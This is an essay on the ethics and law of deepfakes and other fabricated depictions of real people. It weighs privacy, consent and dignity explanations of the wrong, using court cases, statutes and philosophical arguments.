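# Privacy, Consent and Dignity: Three Accounts of What Is Wrong with Fabricated Depictions of Real People

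## Fabricated depictions of real people and three explanations of the wrong

A synthetic likeness is an image, video or audio clip, made or altered with software, that shows an identifiable real person (the depicted person) in a scene that did not happen. A deepfake is a realistic synthetic likeness made with machine learning, in which software finds patterns in example pictures or sounds. The name dates from 2017, when a Reddit user called "deepfake" posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces on other people's bodies.

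At first this took hundreds of photographs of the target and some skill. By 2023 it took one photograph and less than half an hour, according to figures collected in *Defamation in the time of Deepfakes* (George, 2024). In early 2026 people used Grok, the AI tool that xAI built into the social network X, to undress classmates, colleagues and celebrities in ordinary photographs. *Kodak to Deepfakes* (Goodyear, 2026) puts the number of sexualised images in the millions. Such pictures are a form of non-consensual intimate imagery, which means sexual or nude images, real or fabricated, that are made or shared without the agreement of the person depicted.

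Few people defend these pictures, but there are three competing explanations of exactly what is wrong with them. On the privacy account, the wrong is intruding on someone's private life; on the consent account, it is using their likeness without permission; and on the dignity account, it is treating them as less than an equal. The three accounts often support the same judgment about the worst cases but different judgments about milder ones.

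### What counts as a synthetic likeness

A photograph is a record because the scene in front of the lens caused it, while a drawing of the same scene is a depiction, which only portrays it. Photographs can mislead through framing or timing, but Goodyear argues in *Dignity and Deepfakes* that they still capture something that happened. Goodyear adds that the subject of a photograph has some control over what it shows, while the target of a deepfake has none. For example, a man whom a stranger photographs leaving a bar at least chose to go there.

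Phones process every picture they take, so the line between an edited photograph and a synthetic likeness has to be drawn carefully. The European Commission (2026) draws a similar line in its guidelines on the transparency duties in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, based on whether a change affects the "meaning, style or intent" of the content. It treats cropping, sharpening, removing red-eye and blurring a face as harmless, but not swapping a face, reshaping a body, changing someone's skin colour or synthesising realistic speech in a particular person's voice. *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024) raises the awkward case of Google's "best take" feature, which combines several shots into one group photo so that everybody looks good. Read literally, the definition makes the result a synthetic likeness, since the whole group never smiled at the same moment, though it is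 hard to imagine anyone complaining.

A depiction can be fabricated without AI. Someone slowed down a genuine video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi to make her seem drunk, so it showed her speaking as she had not spoken. A fabricated depiction also need not be deceptive, though lawmakers disagree about this. In *Reframing Deepfakes*, Rothman (2026) compared American statutes and found that Pennsylvania's criminal law on forged likenesses covers only fakes likely to deceive a reasonable person, while California's law on intimate images has no such condition. In December 2025, New York dropped a similar deception condition from its law on digital replicas of the dead.

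Wholly invented people fall outside the definition. Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" whose makers presented her to the film industry in 2025, has a realistic face but is not based on a real person. Rothman calls such creations fictional deepfakes and observes that they can fool the public but depict nobody who could suffer as a result. The Commission nevertheless counts a realistic invented person as a "deep fake" for the purposes of the AI Act, though it excludes depictions of dragons or of elephants driving cars. Including invented people makes sense in a rule against misleading viewers, who are equally misled whether or not the face belongs to someone, but not in a rule about what the depicted person may object to.

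Whether a depiction identifies a real person depends mostly on who is looking. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) reviews a century and a half of Western court cases and finds no fixed list of features that make up a likeness. Judges repeatedly ask whether viewers would take the picture to be of that person. A face may not be necessary. An album cover by the rapper Cardi B showed a model, face out of view, with another man's distinctive back tattoo. That man sued, and the court left the jury to decide whether the picture sufficiently identified him. By contrast, the Israeli Supreme Court held that an advertisement with a George Clooney look-alike was not a likeness of Clooney, because a reasonable viewer would see that it was making fun of a rival's campaign. By the same reasoning, a name in a caption can identify someone whom the image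 alone would not, and a private person is identifiable if the people who know them would recognise them.

### Harm, wrong and the deception of viewers

To harm someone is to set back their interests: their health, income, reputation or peace of mind. To wrong someone is to breach what they are owed. A baker who opens a better shop across the road harms the existing baker without wronging him. Conversely, suppose a stranger lets himself into an empty house, sits in an armchair for an hour and leaves everything as it was, and the owner never finds out. She has lost nothing, but he wronged her by entering her house without permission. Philosophers call this a bare wronging, an act that wrongs someone without harming any other interest of theirs.

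Fabricated depictions can do both. In 2018 the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub opened a link and found a pornographic video with her face in it, which strangers then shared tens of thousands of times. George recounts what followed: messages asking her rates for sex, a stay in hospital with anxiety and palpitations, and lasting self-censorship in her work. These are serious harms. But suppose the maker had kept the video on his own laptop and deleted it a week later.

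Writers disagree about that case. Bariach and colleagues hold that most harms arise only when someone distributes a picture, since the maker knows it is fake, though they make exceptions for some sexual images and for images of child abuse. Goodyear also emphasizes distribution. Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, argues that making deepfake pornography of people without their consent wrongs them even before anyone distributes it, and that they have a claim against its production. Both positions can be true, since the first is mainly about harm and the second about wrong. Much of the literature does not distinguish the two. Kirkpatrick, a philosopher at Oxford, sorts existing accounts of the *wrongs* of deepfakes into psychological and reputational harms to victims, damage to our ability to trust images and sounds, and the perpetuation of social injustice. All three are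 harms, and only the first is specifically a harm to the person depicted.

Viewers deceived by a fabricated depiction have a different complaint from the person depicted. Rothman asks whether the person authorised the deepfake and whether it deceives the public into taking it for an authentic recording. The answers vary independently. If a senator approved a fabricated clip of herself pulling a child out of a flood, voters would have a grievance but she would not. If a fabricated nude is clearly marked "AI-generated", nobody is fooled, but the woman in it still objects. Rothman thinks the humiliation is real even without deception, though its scale may differ. The Commission takes a compatible view of its own labelling duty, holding that a label on a deep fake does not affect whether the content is illegal under other laws.

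The same separation applies to harms to people who aren't depicted. Benn points out that if pornography encourages violence against women, it does so through how viewers receive it, regardless of who is depicted. That may be a good reason to restrict pornography, but it cannot be the depicted person's own reason for objecting to this picture of her.

### Why defamation is a fourth complaint

Defamation is the publication of a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation, and some deepfakes clearly fit this definition. A school athletic director near Baltimore fabricated a recording of the principal shouting racist and antisemitic slurs. The school suspended the principal for a time, and he faced threats. He could object to the recording for the same reasons he could object to a false newspaper story, since it was untrue, people believed it, and he nearly lost his job over it.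 The imitation of his voice made the lie more convincing but did not make it a different kind of lie.

It is harder to say whether defamation also covers a fake that everyone knows to be fake. Jessica Ice, who wrote about political deepfakes in 2019, thought that any indication of fakery in the video or on the page would protect a maker who acted in good faith. George disagrees, at least about pornography. George thinks viewers learn from the word "fake" how a clip was made, but that the word does little to cancel what the clip conveys about a woman's sex life, so her reputation still suffers. George may well be right about how viewers react, but the claim still needs an audience, since a statement that reaches no third party defames nobody, and it is still a claim about reputation. Aasha Shaik, one of the critics George answers, objects that this misses the point, which is the violation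 of consent.

Warren and Brandeis (1890) raised a similar objection to defamation in *The Right to Privacy*, when they argued for a new legal right. They wrote that libel law deals with a person's standing among others and does not cover the effect of a publication on the person's own feelings. Defamation therefore cannot explain what is wrong with a labelled fake, an unshared fake or a flattering fake.

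### Three questions to ask of an image

On the privacy account, a fabricated image wrongs the person it depicts if it intrudes on, exposes or takes control of their private life or personal information. If it shows nothing that belongs to their private life, it does not wrong them in this way, even if they dislike it.

On the consent account, a fabricated depiction is wrong if the person did not agree to this use of their likeness, whatever the picture shows or reveals. A fabricated picture of someone reading in a library therefore needs permission as much as a fabricated nude does.

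According to the dignity account, a fabricated image wrongs someone if making or showing it treats or presents them as less than an equal worthy of respect. Philosophers define dignity in several competing ways, but the test is always how the person is treated or presented, and this doesn't depend only on whether something was secret or the person gave permission.

In one hypothetical case, a man finds a holiday snapshot of a colleague on her public profile, uses an app to make a nude version, and shows it to two friends at work, telling them it is fake. On the privacy account, he has taken away her control over who at the office gets to see her naked, even though the body on the screen is not hers. On the consent account, he needed her agreement and did not ask for it. On the dignity account, he has turned a fellow worker into entertainment for himself and his friends. She can make all three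 complaints at once.

If he instead used the same snapshot, again without asking, to make an image of her in a spacesuit on the Moon for the office newsletter, the image would involve nothing private and would not belittle her. She would still have a complaint only under the consent account, and many people will wonder whether she should have one.

### The portable camera and the right to privacy

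The three ideas were already hard to separate in 1890. For most of the nineteenth century, a photographic portrait could not be taken without the sitter's knowledge, and a sitter who had hired the photographer could rely on their contract. In *Pollard v. Photographic Company* (1888), an English court stopped a photographer from exhibiting and selling copies of a woman's portrait because doing so broke an implied term of their contract and was also a breach of confidence. When the judge asked during argument about a likeness taken "on the sly", the woman's lawyer conceded that there would be no contract to rely on.

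In the same year George Eastman brought out the Kodak, the first commercially successful portable camera. Amateurs could now photograph strangers in the street, and a Hawaiian newspaper soon warned readers about the "Kodak fiend" who had caught them off guard outside the post office. Cheap mass-market newspapers, which sold on scandal, spread pictures and gossip far beyond the neighbourhood. The Boston lawyers Warren and Brandeis, the latter a future Supreme Court justice, concluded that contract law could no longer protect privacy.

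American law gave no compensation for hurt feelings caused by an otherwise lawful act, so Warren and Brandeis had to find a right that the photographer or newspaper had breached. They found it in cases about private papers. In *Prince Albert v. Strange* (1849), the court had forbidden a publisher to print even a catalogue describing etchings that Queen Victoria and her husband had made for their own pleasure. Copyright would have prevented copying the etchings but not describing them. Courts also protected private letters that had no literary value. Warren and Brandeis inferred that the judges, whatever they said about property, were really protecting an "inviolate personality", and that the same protection should extend to a person's face, sayings and acts.

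All three accounts can be traced back to Warren and Brandeis's argument. Their complaint that cameras and newspapers invade "the sacred precincts of private and domestic life" is about privacy. Their rule that each person decides whether to make their own thoughts public, and that the right ends once they consent, is about permission. The phrase "inviolate personality" and their worry about mental pain worse than bodily injury seem closer to dignity. Warren and Brandeis had little reason to separate these concerns, because a secretly taken photograph of someone's home life usually raises all three. Software that can put anyone in any scene produces cases that raise only one or two.

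Some of what they wrote applies surprisingly well to fabricated pictures. They argued that truth should be no defence, because the right should prevent not just inaccurate portrayals of private life but "its being depicted at all". The victim should not have to prove malice either, just as in a case of trespass. They even condemned descriptions of a woman's face and body "colored to suit a gross and depraved imagination", which comes close to describing a nudifying app.

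Writers still mix these ideas. Goodyear says that deepfakes injure dignity, but uses the term to cover loss of control over one's image, which belongs to the consent account, and damage to reputation, which belongs to defamation, as well as shame. American lawyers later divided the 1890 right into four privacy torts and a right of publicity, which lets people control certain uses of their name, image or voice, today mostly commercial ones. A rule's label is therefore a poor guide to the idea behind it.

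### What depends on the choice

The choice of account determines who may complain. If the wrong is the lack of permission, the complaint belongs to the depicted person or to whoever can give permission for them. For a dead person, that may be the estate, meaning the heirs or representatives who hold the person's rights. If the wrong is degradation, it is less clear that one person's agreement removes the wrong, because other women in the office might reasonably feel that the fabricated nude insulted them too.

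The three rules also allow different exemptions. Warren and Brandeis allowed the press to report private facts of legitimate public interest, so a newspaper could mention the speech impediment of a would-be congressman but not that of a retiring private citizen. This exemption fits naturally within a privacy rule. A pure consent rule does not allow it, so anyone who wants to protect satire of politicians under such a rule must add free speech as a separate principle. A dignity rule allows the respectful moon picture without the subject's permission, but might forbid a degrading picture even with it.

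The main remedy for someone who has lost control of private matters is to stop the picture from circulating. Someone who didn't give permission has a case for deletion even if nobody else ever saw the picture, though a fee agreed afterwards might also satisfy them. A fee is a poor remedy for humiliation, for which an apology or public acknowledgement seems more fitting.

These differences have practical consequences. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the US Congress passed in 2025, requires platforms to remove intimate images, including fabricated ones, within 48 hours of a victim's notice. Goodyear points out that the Act gives victims no right to sue a platform that ignores them. The colleague in the fabricated nude could use the Act if the picture went online, but the singer Kelly Clarkson could not use it against a fake advertisement for weight-loss gummies that showed her face and imitated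 her voice, because the advertisement contained no intimate images.

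## Judging a depiction by privacy

On the privacy account, the test for a synthetic likeness is whether it reveals, or gives someone access to, something private about the person it depicts. A secretly taken photograph of a man in his shower plainly does, while a picture of him buying bread does not, whether a camera took it or software generated it. A fabricated picture of him in the shower is harder to classify. It concerns a private matter, but nobody has watched him wash, and the body in the picture is someone else's or no one's. Much of the dispute about deepfakes and privacy is over whether a picture can invade privacy just by being about something private, or whether viewers must learn something about the person from it.

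### Prosser's four torts

In 1960 the legal scholar William Prosser reviewed some three hundred American court decisions on invasion of privacy and sorted them into four torts, or civil wrongs for which the victim can sue. Prosser thought the four had little in common beyond the name. Most states now recognise at least some of them, and a fabricated image fits some better than others.

Intrusion means deliberately prying into someone's private affairs in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. It doesn't require publication, so a landlord who hides a microphone in a tenant's bedroom commits it even if he tells nobody what he heard. The tort is harder to apply to the man who makes a nude version of his colleague's holiday snapshot. He needn't have published the image to be liable, but he looked only at a picture she had posted herself. In *Pornographic Deep Fakes*, Keren-Paz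 (2025) argues that privacy law should cover fabricated intimate images of real people, but finds intrusion a hard fit because making such an image crosses no physical boundary. Keren-Paz answers that victims and the public regard fabricated and authentic images as about equally harmful, so the unauthorised gaze is intrusive in both cases. Keren-Paz also considers the legal scholar Hariharan's account, on which watching someone without their consent can interfere with their bodily integrity. Using a nudifying app might count, since the app has to start from a true image of its target. Keren-Paz admits, however, that this reasoning resembles a right of publicity and isn't limited to intimate images. It might therefore make the picture of the colleague on the Moon an intrusion as well.

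Disclosure of private facts means giving publicity to a matter of someone's private life in which the public has no legitimate interest. The prevailing view is that the facts must be true, which would rule out a picture of a fabricated body. "Publicity" also normally means a wide audience, so showing the picture to two friends at work would probably not be enough.

False light means publicly presenting someone in a misleading and highly offensive way, while knowing that the impression is false or not caring whether it is. A deceptive deepfake fits this well, because falsity is part of the definition. The legal scholar Melville Nimmer gave nearly the same example in 1968, arguing that a young woman would be no less humiliated by a published nude if the body under her face were someone else's. But false light overlaps so much with defamation that some state courts have refused to recognise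 it. A clearly labelled fake may also mislead nobody and so fall outside it. False light doesn't require anything private either, so a fabricated clip of a well-known pacifist cheering at a weapons fair could qualify.

Appropriation means using someone's name or likeness for one's own benefit. A fake advertisement easily qualifies, whatever the picture shows, so the tort belongs with the consent account. The two torts that fit deepfakes best therefore have the least to do with private life.

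Lawyers have not always chosen the torts that fit best on paper. Keren-Paz describes what seems to be the first American civil suit over a fabricated intimate image. The plaintiff was 14, and a classmate had made and shared the picture. The suit combined statutory claims with the torts of disclosure and intrusion, but did not include false light or defamation. Szemok-Uto (2023) concluded in *We Are Not Ready for Deepfakes* that Canada's privacy torts do not adequately address the harm of targeted deepfakes.

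### The argument that a fabricated body reveals nothing

The prevailing reading of the disclosure tort has a philosophical counterpart. Koplin and Bhatia (2026), in *Why Deepfake Porn Harms Victims Even Though It's Not Really Them*, an article for The Conversation, accept that privacy is the most common explanation of what is wrong with deepfake pornography and argue that it is mistaken. Their reasoning can be set out in five steps:

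1. A picture violates someone's sexual privacy only if it conveys information that is particular to them, such as identifying details of their body or the way they express themselves sexually.
2. Facts that hold for nearly everybody are not particular to anyone.
3. Face-swapping software puts a person's face on somebody else's footage, and generative software builds a body from patterns it learned in training. Neither draws on the person's own unclothed body.
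4. So whatever the fabricated body conveys about the person is either generic or made up.
5. So the picture does not violate the person's sexual privacy.

The first two steps rely on a contrast between sharing details of someone's sexual history, which violates their privacy, and announcing that "they probably have nipples", which does not. Koplin and Bhatia think deepfakes look convincing only because human bodies are roughly alike in the ways that matter for sexual imagery. They know that some victims feel others have "seen them naked", but regard this as a misconception that makes the harm worse. The makers of nudifying apps sell the same misconception as a fantasy of access to another person's body without her agreement.

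Koplin and Bhatia still object to making such pictures, even in private. They argue that people have a broader interest in how others depict and see them, and that a vivid picture can distort a viewer's idea of someone more than a daydream would. Many people also find it devastating to learn that others are viewing such images of them, and Koplin and Bhatia consider this reason enough to condemn the practice. They end by calling it an act of disrespect, which fits the dignity account. Benn instead bases the complaint on consent, and Kirkpatrick's *Deepfakes at Face Value* (2026) bases it on a person's authority over their own image.

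The third step, a claim about software, holds up reasonably well. A nudifying app may get a woman's height, build and skin tone roughly right, but anyone could already see those in the snapshot. It may also put a mole in the right place by luck, but a viewer learns nothing from that because he has no reason to trust the mole more than the rest of the picture. If software could reliably predict hidden features, such as an early pregnancy, from visible ones, the argument would fail for those features.

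The first step is more controversial, because it assumes that only true information can violate privacy. In *Can Deepfakes Violate an Individual's Moral Right to Privacy?*, Lundgren (2025) calls the status of false information an often ignored but highly contentious issue, and tries to settle it using only premises that every conception of a moral right to privacy must accept. This method is attractive because most replies to the no-information argument depend on a particular theory of what privacy is for.

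### Whether false information can be private

Keren-Paz argues that privacy attaches to topics, and so to every claim about them. He compares a topic to a gene and the possible claims about it to the gene's variants, called alleles. If the gene is private, so are all its alleles. For example, if the size of a man's penis is private, then announcing that it measures 8, 12 or 20 centimetres is equally a breach, although at most one of these figures is true. Part of the value of privacy, on this view, is that it spares people seemingly informed discussion of such things. A person's naked body is a private topic, so any depiction of it without consent breaches their privacy, however inaccurate.

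There are also practical arguments for letting privacy law cover false claims. If it covered only true claims and defamation only false ones, victims would have to establish in court whether a claim was true. Keren-Paz gives the example of a gay youth from a conservative religious community whom someone threatens to expose. A court order keeping his name out of the newspapers would not help much if he had to discuss his sexuality in front of his parents. A woman suing over a fabricated nude might have to testify about how her real body differs from it. Defamation would also require the court to agree that being gay, or being seen naked, lowers a person in the eyes of right-thinking people.

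English law largely accepts that false information can be private. In *McKennitt v. Ash* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that a privacy claim depends on whether the information is private, not on whether it is true. Keren-Paz acknowledges that some privacy scholars doubt how much the case settles, partly because it involved a mix of true and false claims.

These arguments give courts good reason not to demand proof of truth, but they do not quite show that a false picture exposes anyone, because strictly speaking nobody can reveal what isn't true. The comparison with genes is more persuasive if the wrong is a kind of intrusion. Suppose a manager announced at a staff meeting that a named employee probably had nipples. Nobody would learn anything, but she could reasonably feel that he had intruded on something that was none of her colleagues' business. Koplin and Bhatia's example sounds harmless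 mainly because it is about nobody in particular. Their argument shows that a fabricated nude discloses nothing, but it leaves open whether making someone's body a topic is itself an invasion. A critic could answer that the manager insulted her and did not invade her privacy. Both descriptions seem reasonable, and the privacy and dignity accounts may simply overlap in this case.

Keren-Paz proposes liability for anyone who distributes a realistic intimate fake of an identifiable person, and in principle for anyone who makes, hosts or views one. The proposal would also protect someone who happens to look like an invented character in a pornographic image, if viewers would reasonably think the picture shows her. Pictures of invented people who resemble nobody would create no liability, because there would be no victim to bring a claim.

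Keren-Paz makes an exception for people who make a picture purely for their own use, treating this as a form of fantasy. If such a picture gets out, its maker would be liable even if they were not at fault. Keren-Paz also sees much merit in liability if the depicted person merely learns that the picture exists. This is hard to explain in terms of privacy, because no one sees anything new of her when she finds out, although she now has a reason to be distressed.

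Labelled fakes are the hardest part of the proposal, and Keren-Paz admits being unsure about them. English defamation law offers little help. In *Charleston v. News Group Newspapers* (1995), two actors from a popular television series sued a newspaper for printing pictures of their faces on other people's naked bodies. They lost because the accompanying article made clear that the pictures were fake. Keren-Paz replies with psychological evidence that disclaimers work badly. Wegner and others found that telling people that "Jeanie" had *not* slapped her little brother hurt her reputation about as much as telling them that she had. This is useful evidence against the idea that a label removes all harm, but it concerns only reputation.

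One objection to the privacy account is that a labelled sexual picture is an insult, so the law should treat it as harassment. Keren-Paz discusses a 2015 concert leaflet that showed the Israeli politician Ayelet Shaked half undressed, with an armband resembling a swastika, and considers the armband fair, if vile, comment on her politics, but the undressing unfair because it attacked her as a woman. Keren-Paz argues that the undressing is still a matter for privacy law, because it humiliates only by drawing on something private and taboo. That explains why people who want to humiliate a woman choose nudity. But the objection to the leaflet would be much the same if no viewer thought they were glimpsing Shaked's real body, so the dignity account seems to describe the objection better.

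### Privacy as control over relationships

Another reply starts from our interest in how others see us, which Koplin and Bhatia recognise but do not count as part of privacy. Moosavian (2026), in *Saving 'Souls'?*, reviews the reasons philosophers and judges give for protecting privacy. These reasons include respect for dignity, people's freedom to decide how to present themselves, and the conditions for love, friendship and trust. People behave differently with a partner, a doctor and an employer, and they keep these relationships distinct partly by controlling what each one sees.

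A fabricated nude can upset this arrangement even if every detail is wrong. The two friends in the office have now looked at their colleague in a way she would have reserved for a partner, and they may find it hard to forget at the next meeting. They know nothing new about her, but the man with the app has changed how they relate to her, and she had no say in it. This seems to be much of what victims mean when they say that others have seen them naked, and it doesn't assume that they are confused about whose body it was.

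Some philosophers develop this thought into a right not to have others tamper with one's social identity, which is roughly who a person is to the people they deal with. Anyone who deliberately spreads a false depiction of a living person without their consent violates this right, because people have an interest in managing their own relationships. Realistic video is a more serious violation than a written story, since viewers find it harder to doubt what they seem to have seen. A silly face swap in a superhero film does no wrong because it changes nobody's relationships.

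This right applies clearly to pictures that circulate. It applies less clearly to a picture that the maker keeps to himself, because tampering implies an intention to change how people relate to the victim, and he may have no such intention. The right also extends well beyond private life. A fabricated clip of a teacher shouting slogans at a political rally tampers with her social identity, even though a rally is a public event. So does a fabricated video of a shy accountant pulling a child from a river, if his town starts treating him as a hero. He may have a fair complaint, but it would be odd to call the video an invasion of privacy. The argument about relationships is most convincing when the picture concerns something people normally share with only a few others, such as their bodies.

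Moosavian wants English courts to develop the tort of misuse of private information along these lines. A claimant must show a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the court then weighs the claim against freedom of expression. Moosavian thinks the tort already covers false written information, so excluding false pictures and sound would be illogical, though only some deepfakes would be serious enough to count. The courts would first have to decide whether to follow the stronger continental approach, which protects a person's image as such. If they did, a claimant could object to a picture without pointing to anything private in it, and English privacy law would in effect be applying the consent account.

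### Data protection and inaccurate data

Data protection law seems to offer a simpler answer. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The information need not be true. The regulation requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected, and neither rule would make sense if personal data had to be true. If a credit agency wrongly records that a man has defaulted on a loan, the entry is still his personal data. By the same reasoning, a fabricated picture of an identifiable woman can be her personal data.

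This is good evidence that the law sometimes treats false information as a person's own concern. It gives weaker support to the privacy account, because personal data need not be private. A name on a staff list is personal data, and so is the picture of the colleague on the Moon. A rule that covers both that picture and the nude cannot explain why the nude is so much worse. The GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activities, so it may not apply to a man who makes a picture at home and shows it to nobody.

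The right to correction also fits fabricated nudes badly. The man with the false loan record objects to its inaccuracy, so he wants the agency to replace it with a true one. The woman in the fabricated nude objects mainly to the kind of picture it is. She wants it removed rather than corrected, because an accurate version would be a far worse invasion of her privacy.

### When everyone expects a fake

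Another argument against the privacy account is that fabricated nudes will stop invading anyone's privacy once viewers know how easily they are made. On this view, a fabricated nude feels like exposure because people half believe that they are seeing the real person. When everybody knows that an app can put any face on any body, they will stop drawing conclusions from such pictures. People whose genuine photographs leak might even benefit, since they could plausibly say that those were fake too.

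This would probably weaken claims of false light, which depend on what viewers believe. But much of the injury remains even when viewers don't believe the depiction, as with labelled fakes. *How AI-generated sexual images cause real harm* (Fisher, 2026) argues that realistic sexual images can cause severe distress even when viewers know they are fake. *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power* (Mahr, 2026) cites a growing body of research that identifies the central harm as making and circulating the images without consent, rather than deceiving viewers.

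The argument also moves too quickly from what people expect to what they are entitled to. If everyone in a village steamed open everyone else's letters, the villagers would come to expect it, but their neighbours would still be invading their privacy. An expectation of privacy can be reasonable even when experience suggests that others will ignore it. The same may be true of an expectation that classmates will not pass round nude pictures of each other, real or fabricated.

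### Fabricated images that reveal something true

General disbelief would also do little to help someone if a fabricated picture of them contains a real secret. Software can combine true and false details in any proportion. Moosavian mentions *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020), a documentary about LGBTQ+ people fleeing persecution, which told their true story but hid their identities by laying volunteers' faces over theirs. Someone with worse motives can keep a person's name and secret and invent everything else.

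Suppose a man makes a fabricated nude of his former partner and adds the surgical scar that she has always kept covered. The rest of the body is invented, but the scar is hers, and he knows about it because she once trusted him. Anyone who knows that they were together has some reason to believe that detail. Even under Koplin and Bhatia's argument, this would be a violation, since the scar is the kind of particular information that they think sexual privacy protects. Labelling the picture "AI-generated" would not help much, because viewers would learn how he made it but not which parts were true, and she could not honestly deny all of it.

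The secret does not have to be sexual. A hospital clerk who has read a neighbour's file could make a video of him receiving chemotherapy, or use a copy of his voice to announce the diagnosis. The scene never happened, but other people now know he has cancer. If he had been healthy and the clerk had made up the illness, he could still object that the video was a lie about a private matter, but it would not have revealed a secret.

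Sometimes a fabricated picture exposes a truth that its maker didn't know. Suppose some boys fabricate a photograph of a classmate kissing another boy to tease him, and he is gay but has told nobody. His parents ask him about the picture, and he has to lie, tell the truth or say nothing, which they may take as an answer. The picture contained no information about him, but it took away his control over when to tell them.

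A maker may also invade someone's privacy to get his material. If the man in the office had taken the snapshot from a private album on his colleague's phone, he would have invaded her privacy by opening the album, even if he used the snapshot only to make the picture of her on the Moon.

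## Judging a depiction by consent

Under the consent account, a depiction is acceptable if and only if the person shown permitted that use of their likeness, so the fabricated nude of the colleague and the picture of her on the Moon both fail. She posted the original snapshot herself, but that gave people permission only to look at it, not to put it through an app.

The consent test needs an argument, because people can do many things that concern others without needing their permission. A man may write about a colleague in his diary, describe her to his wife or imagine her on the Moon without asking her. Defenders of the consent account have to explain why making a picture of her is different.

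### From consent to an act to consent to an image

Benn begins by asking what a person depicted in a deepfake can complain about. People who object to pornography on behalf of those it shows usually object to what happened in front of the camera, such as coercion or abuse, but in a deepfake nothing happened to the depicted person in front of a camera.

Benn first distinguishes an act from an image of it. A couple who have sex in a rented flat with a hidden camera agreed to the sex but not to the recording. They did nothing wrong, but whoever installed the camera wronged them. In other settings too, whether an act is wrong doesn't settle whether photographing it is wrong. A witness may give evidence in an English court, but photographing her there is a crime, while a journalist may rightly photograph a war crime. Sexual images therefore need separate consent, whatever the people in them agreed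 to do.

Benn thinks an image can be "of" somebody in two ways. The person may be identifiable in it, or they may have a material connection to it, meaning that light from their body helped to cause the picture. A photograph of someone's feet is still a photograph of them, even if they could not pick it out themselves. Benn borrows an example from the critic Susan Sontag, who thought that people would prefer a faded, barely legible photograph of Shakespeare to a splendid painted portrait. They would value the photograph because he had been there when it was taken.

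Both connections can survive editing. Photographers combined negatives in the 1850s, and Victorian portrait studios routinely removed freckles and slimmed waists. Some phone apps now apply a filter before the user takes the picture, so no unaltered original exists. If the owner of the hidden camera ran his footage through such a filter, the couple's complaint would be just as strong. Benn concludes that no line between photographs and doctored images is sharp enough for consent to matter on only one side of it.

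Finally, a change of content or setting can turn an innocent image into pornography. Benn follows the philosopher Michael Rea, who counts material as pornography when it is reasonable to expect most of its intended audience to use it as pornography. For example, a nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe was not pornography when it appeared in *Life*, but it would be in *Hustler*. Someone who posts a photograph of a stranger at the beach on a hard-core website has made pornography of her, and so has someone who puts her face on a performer's body. Since making pornography of a person requires their consent, both have wronged her.

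The idea of a material connection is the most debatable part of this argument. A photographer also helps cause a photograph, but it is not a picture of the photographer. Benn discusses a reviewer's example in which someone leaves a smeared handprint in the wet paint of a fence and the fence's owner uses it in a pornographic image. Benn admits that no answer would satisfy everyone, and settles for the view that where there is a causal link, the claim gets stronger as the resemblance increases. If an artist took one pixel from a woman's photograph to set the skin colour of an invented body, she would probably have no claim.

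Image generators make this answer harder to defend. They learn from huge numbers of photographs, so every body they produce has some causal link to all the people in those photographs. Benn notes that if such links never break, everyone whose picture helped to train a system could object to any pornography it makes. Nobody could get permission from that many people. It seems better to judge generated pictures mainly by whether someone is identifiable in them, and Benn suggests that a wholly generated image can wrong someone if its maker intends viewers to recognise them.

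### A video that nobody else can ever see

Benn's argument concerns production, so it implies that a sexual deepfake is wrong even if the maker never shows it to anyone. The philosopher Carl Öhman devised a case that isolates this claim. A woman posts pictures and videos of herself online, and a man uses them to make a pornographic deepfake of her. The technology guarantees that nobody but him can ever see the video or learn that it exists, so her reputation, career and peace of mind are safe.

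Öhman expects most people to think the man has still done something wrong. But most people also think ordinary sexual fantasies are permissible, and the video seems to differ from a vivid fantasy only in being on a screen. Anyone who condemns the video but excuses the fantasy has to find a morally relevant difference between them.

Öhman's own solution is to judge the practice rather than the single video. Considered alone, the man's video is no worse than a fantasy. But men make most deepfake pornography, mostly of women, and the practice as a whole helps to reduce women to sexual objects, even if nobody can trace that effect to any one video. Sexual fantasy in general plays no comparable role. The isolated case makes us uneasy because we cannot put the practice out of our minds. This would also explain why a deepfake of a famous actress seems worse than one of a powerful male politician.

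If Öhman is right, the woman in the example has no complaint of her own and only shares in one that belongs to women generally. Kirkpatrick objects that we still have the intuition that the victim is wronged when he is a rich, white, heterosexual Western man. On Kirkpatrick's view, sexism explains how serious most deepfake pornography is and what it does in society, but not what is wrong with using a particular person's face. Öhman could answer that we feel less sure about the rich man, or that our reaction to him carries over from more familiar cases. It is difficult to see how a thought experiment could decide between them.

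### Authority over one's image

Kirkpatrick's explanation starts from bare wrongings, such as a stranger's harmless visit to an empty house. The philosopher David Owens accounts for them by saying that people have an interest in authority itself, in being able to decide what others may do. For example, a woman might promise a friend that she will not photograph him, then secretly do so without his ever finding out or being harmed. But her promise had given him the power to decide whether she could take the picture, and she ignored that power.

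Kirkpatrick argues that we have a similar authority over our faces and voices now that software can use them to create new performances. Each person has an interest in being the sole author of what they appear to do. The man in Öhman's case made a woman "perform" an act that she had not chosen, and keeping the result secret does not give her back the choice. Labeling it as fabricated would not make it permissible either, just as admitting to a forgery does not make the forgery permissible.

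Two examples support this. In the first, a woman owes a man £50 and intends to pay him. Before she can, he steals her chequebook, forges her signature on a cheque for exactly £50 and cashes it. He gets only the money he was owed, but the payment was hers to make. Kirkpatrick adds that the man would have wronged her even if a fatal accident had stopped him from cashing the cheque.

In the second case, a pornographic film actor has performed a scene and agreed to its release. Someone then hires a body double to re-enact it frame by frame and puts the actor's face on the double. The copy looks exactly like the original. It exposes nothing the public has not already seen, and it gives no false idea of the actor's work. Theories based on privacy or social identity therefore offer little basis for objecting to it. Kirkpatrick thinks the actor still has a complaint, because agreeing to one performance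 did not authorise anybody to generate another.

The film example is more useful than the cheque example because it removes both exposure and misrepresentation. Some of our sympathy for the actor may be about lost income, but we could suppose that the actor loses none. The cheque is a weaker parallel to a hidden video because cheques exist to move money, and a man who forges one has at least prepared to take some. If he had copied the account holder's signature to practise his handwriting and then burned the page, it would be odd to say that he had wronged her. A video that nobody else can see might be like either the forged cheque or the burned page.

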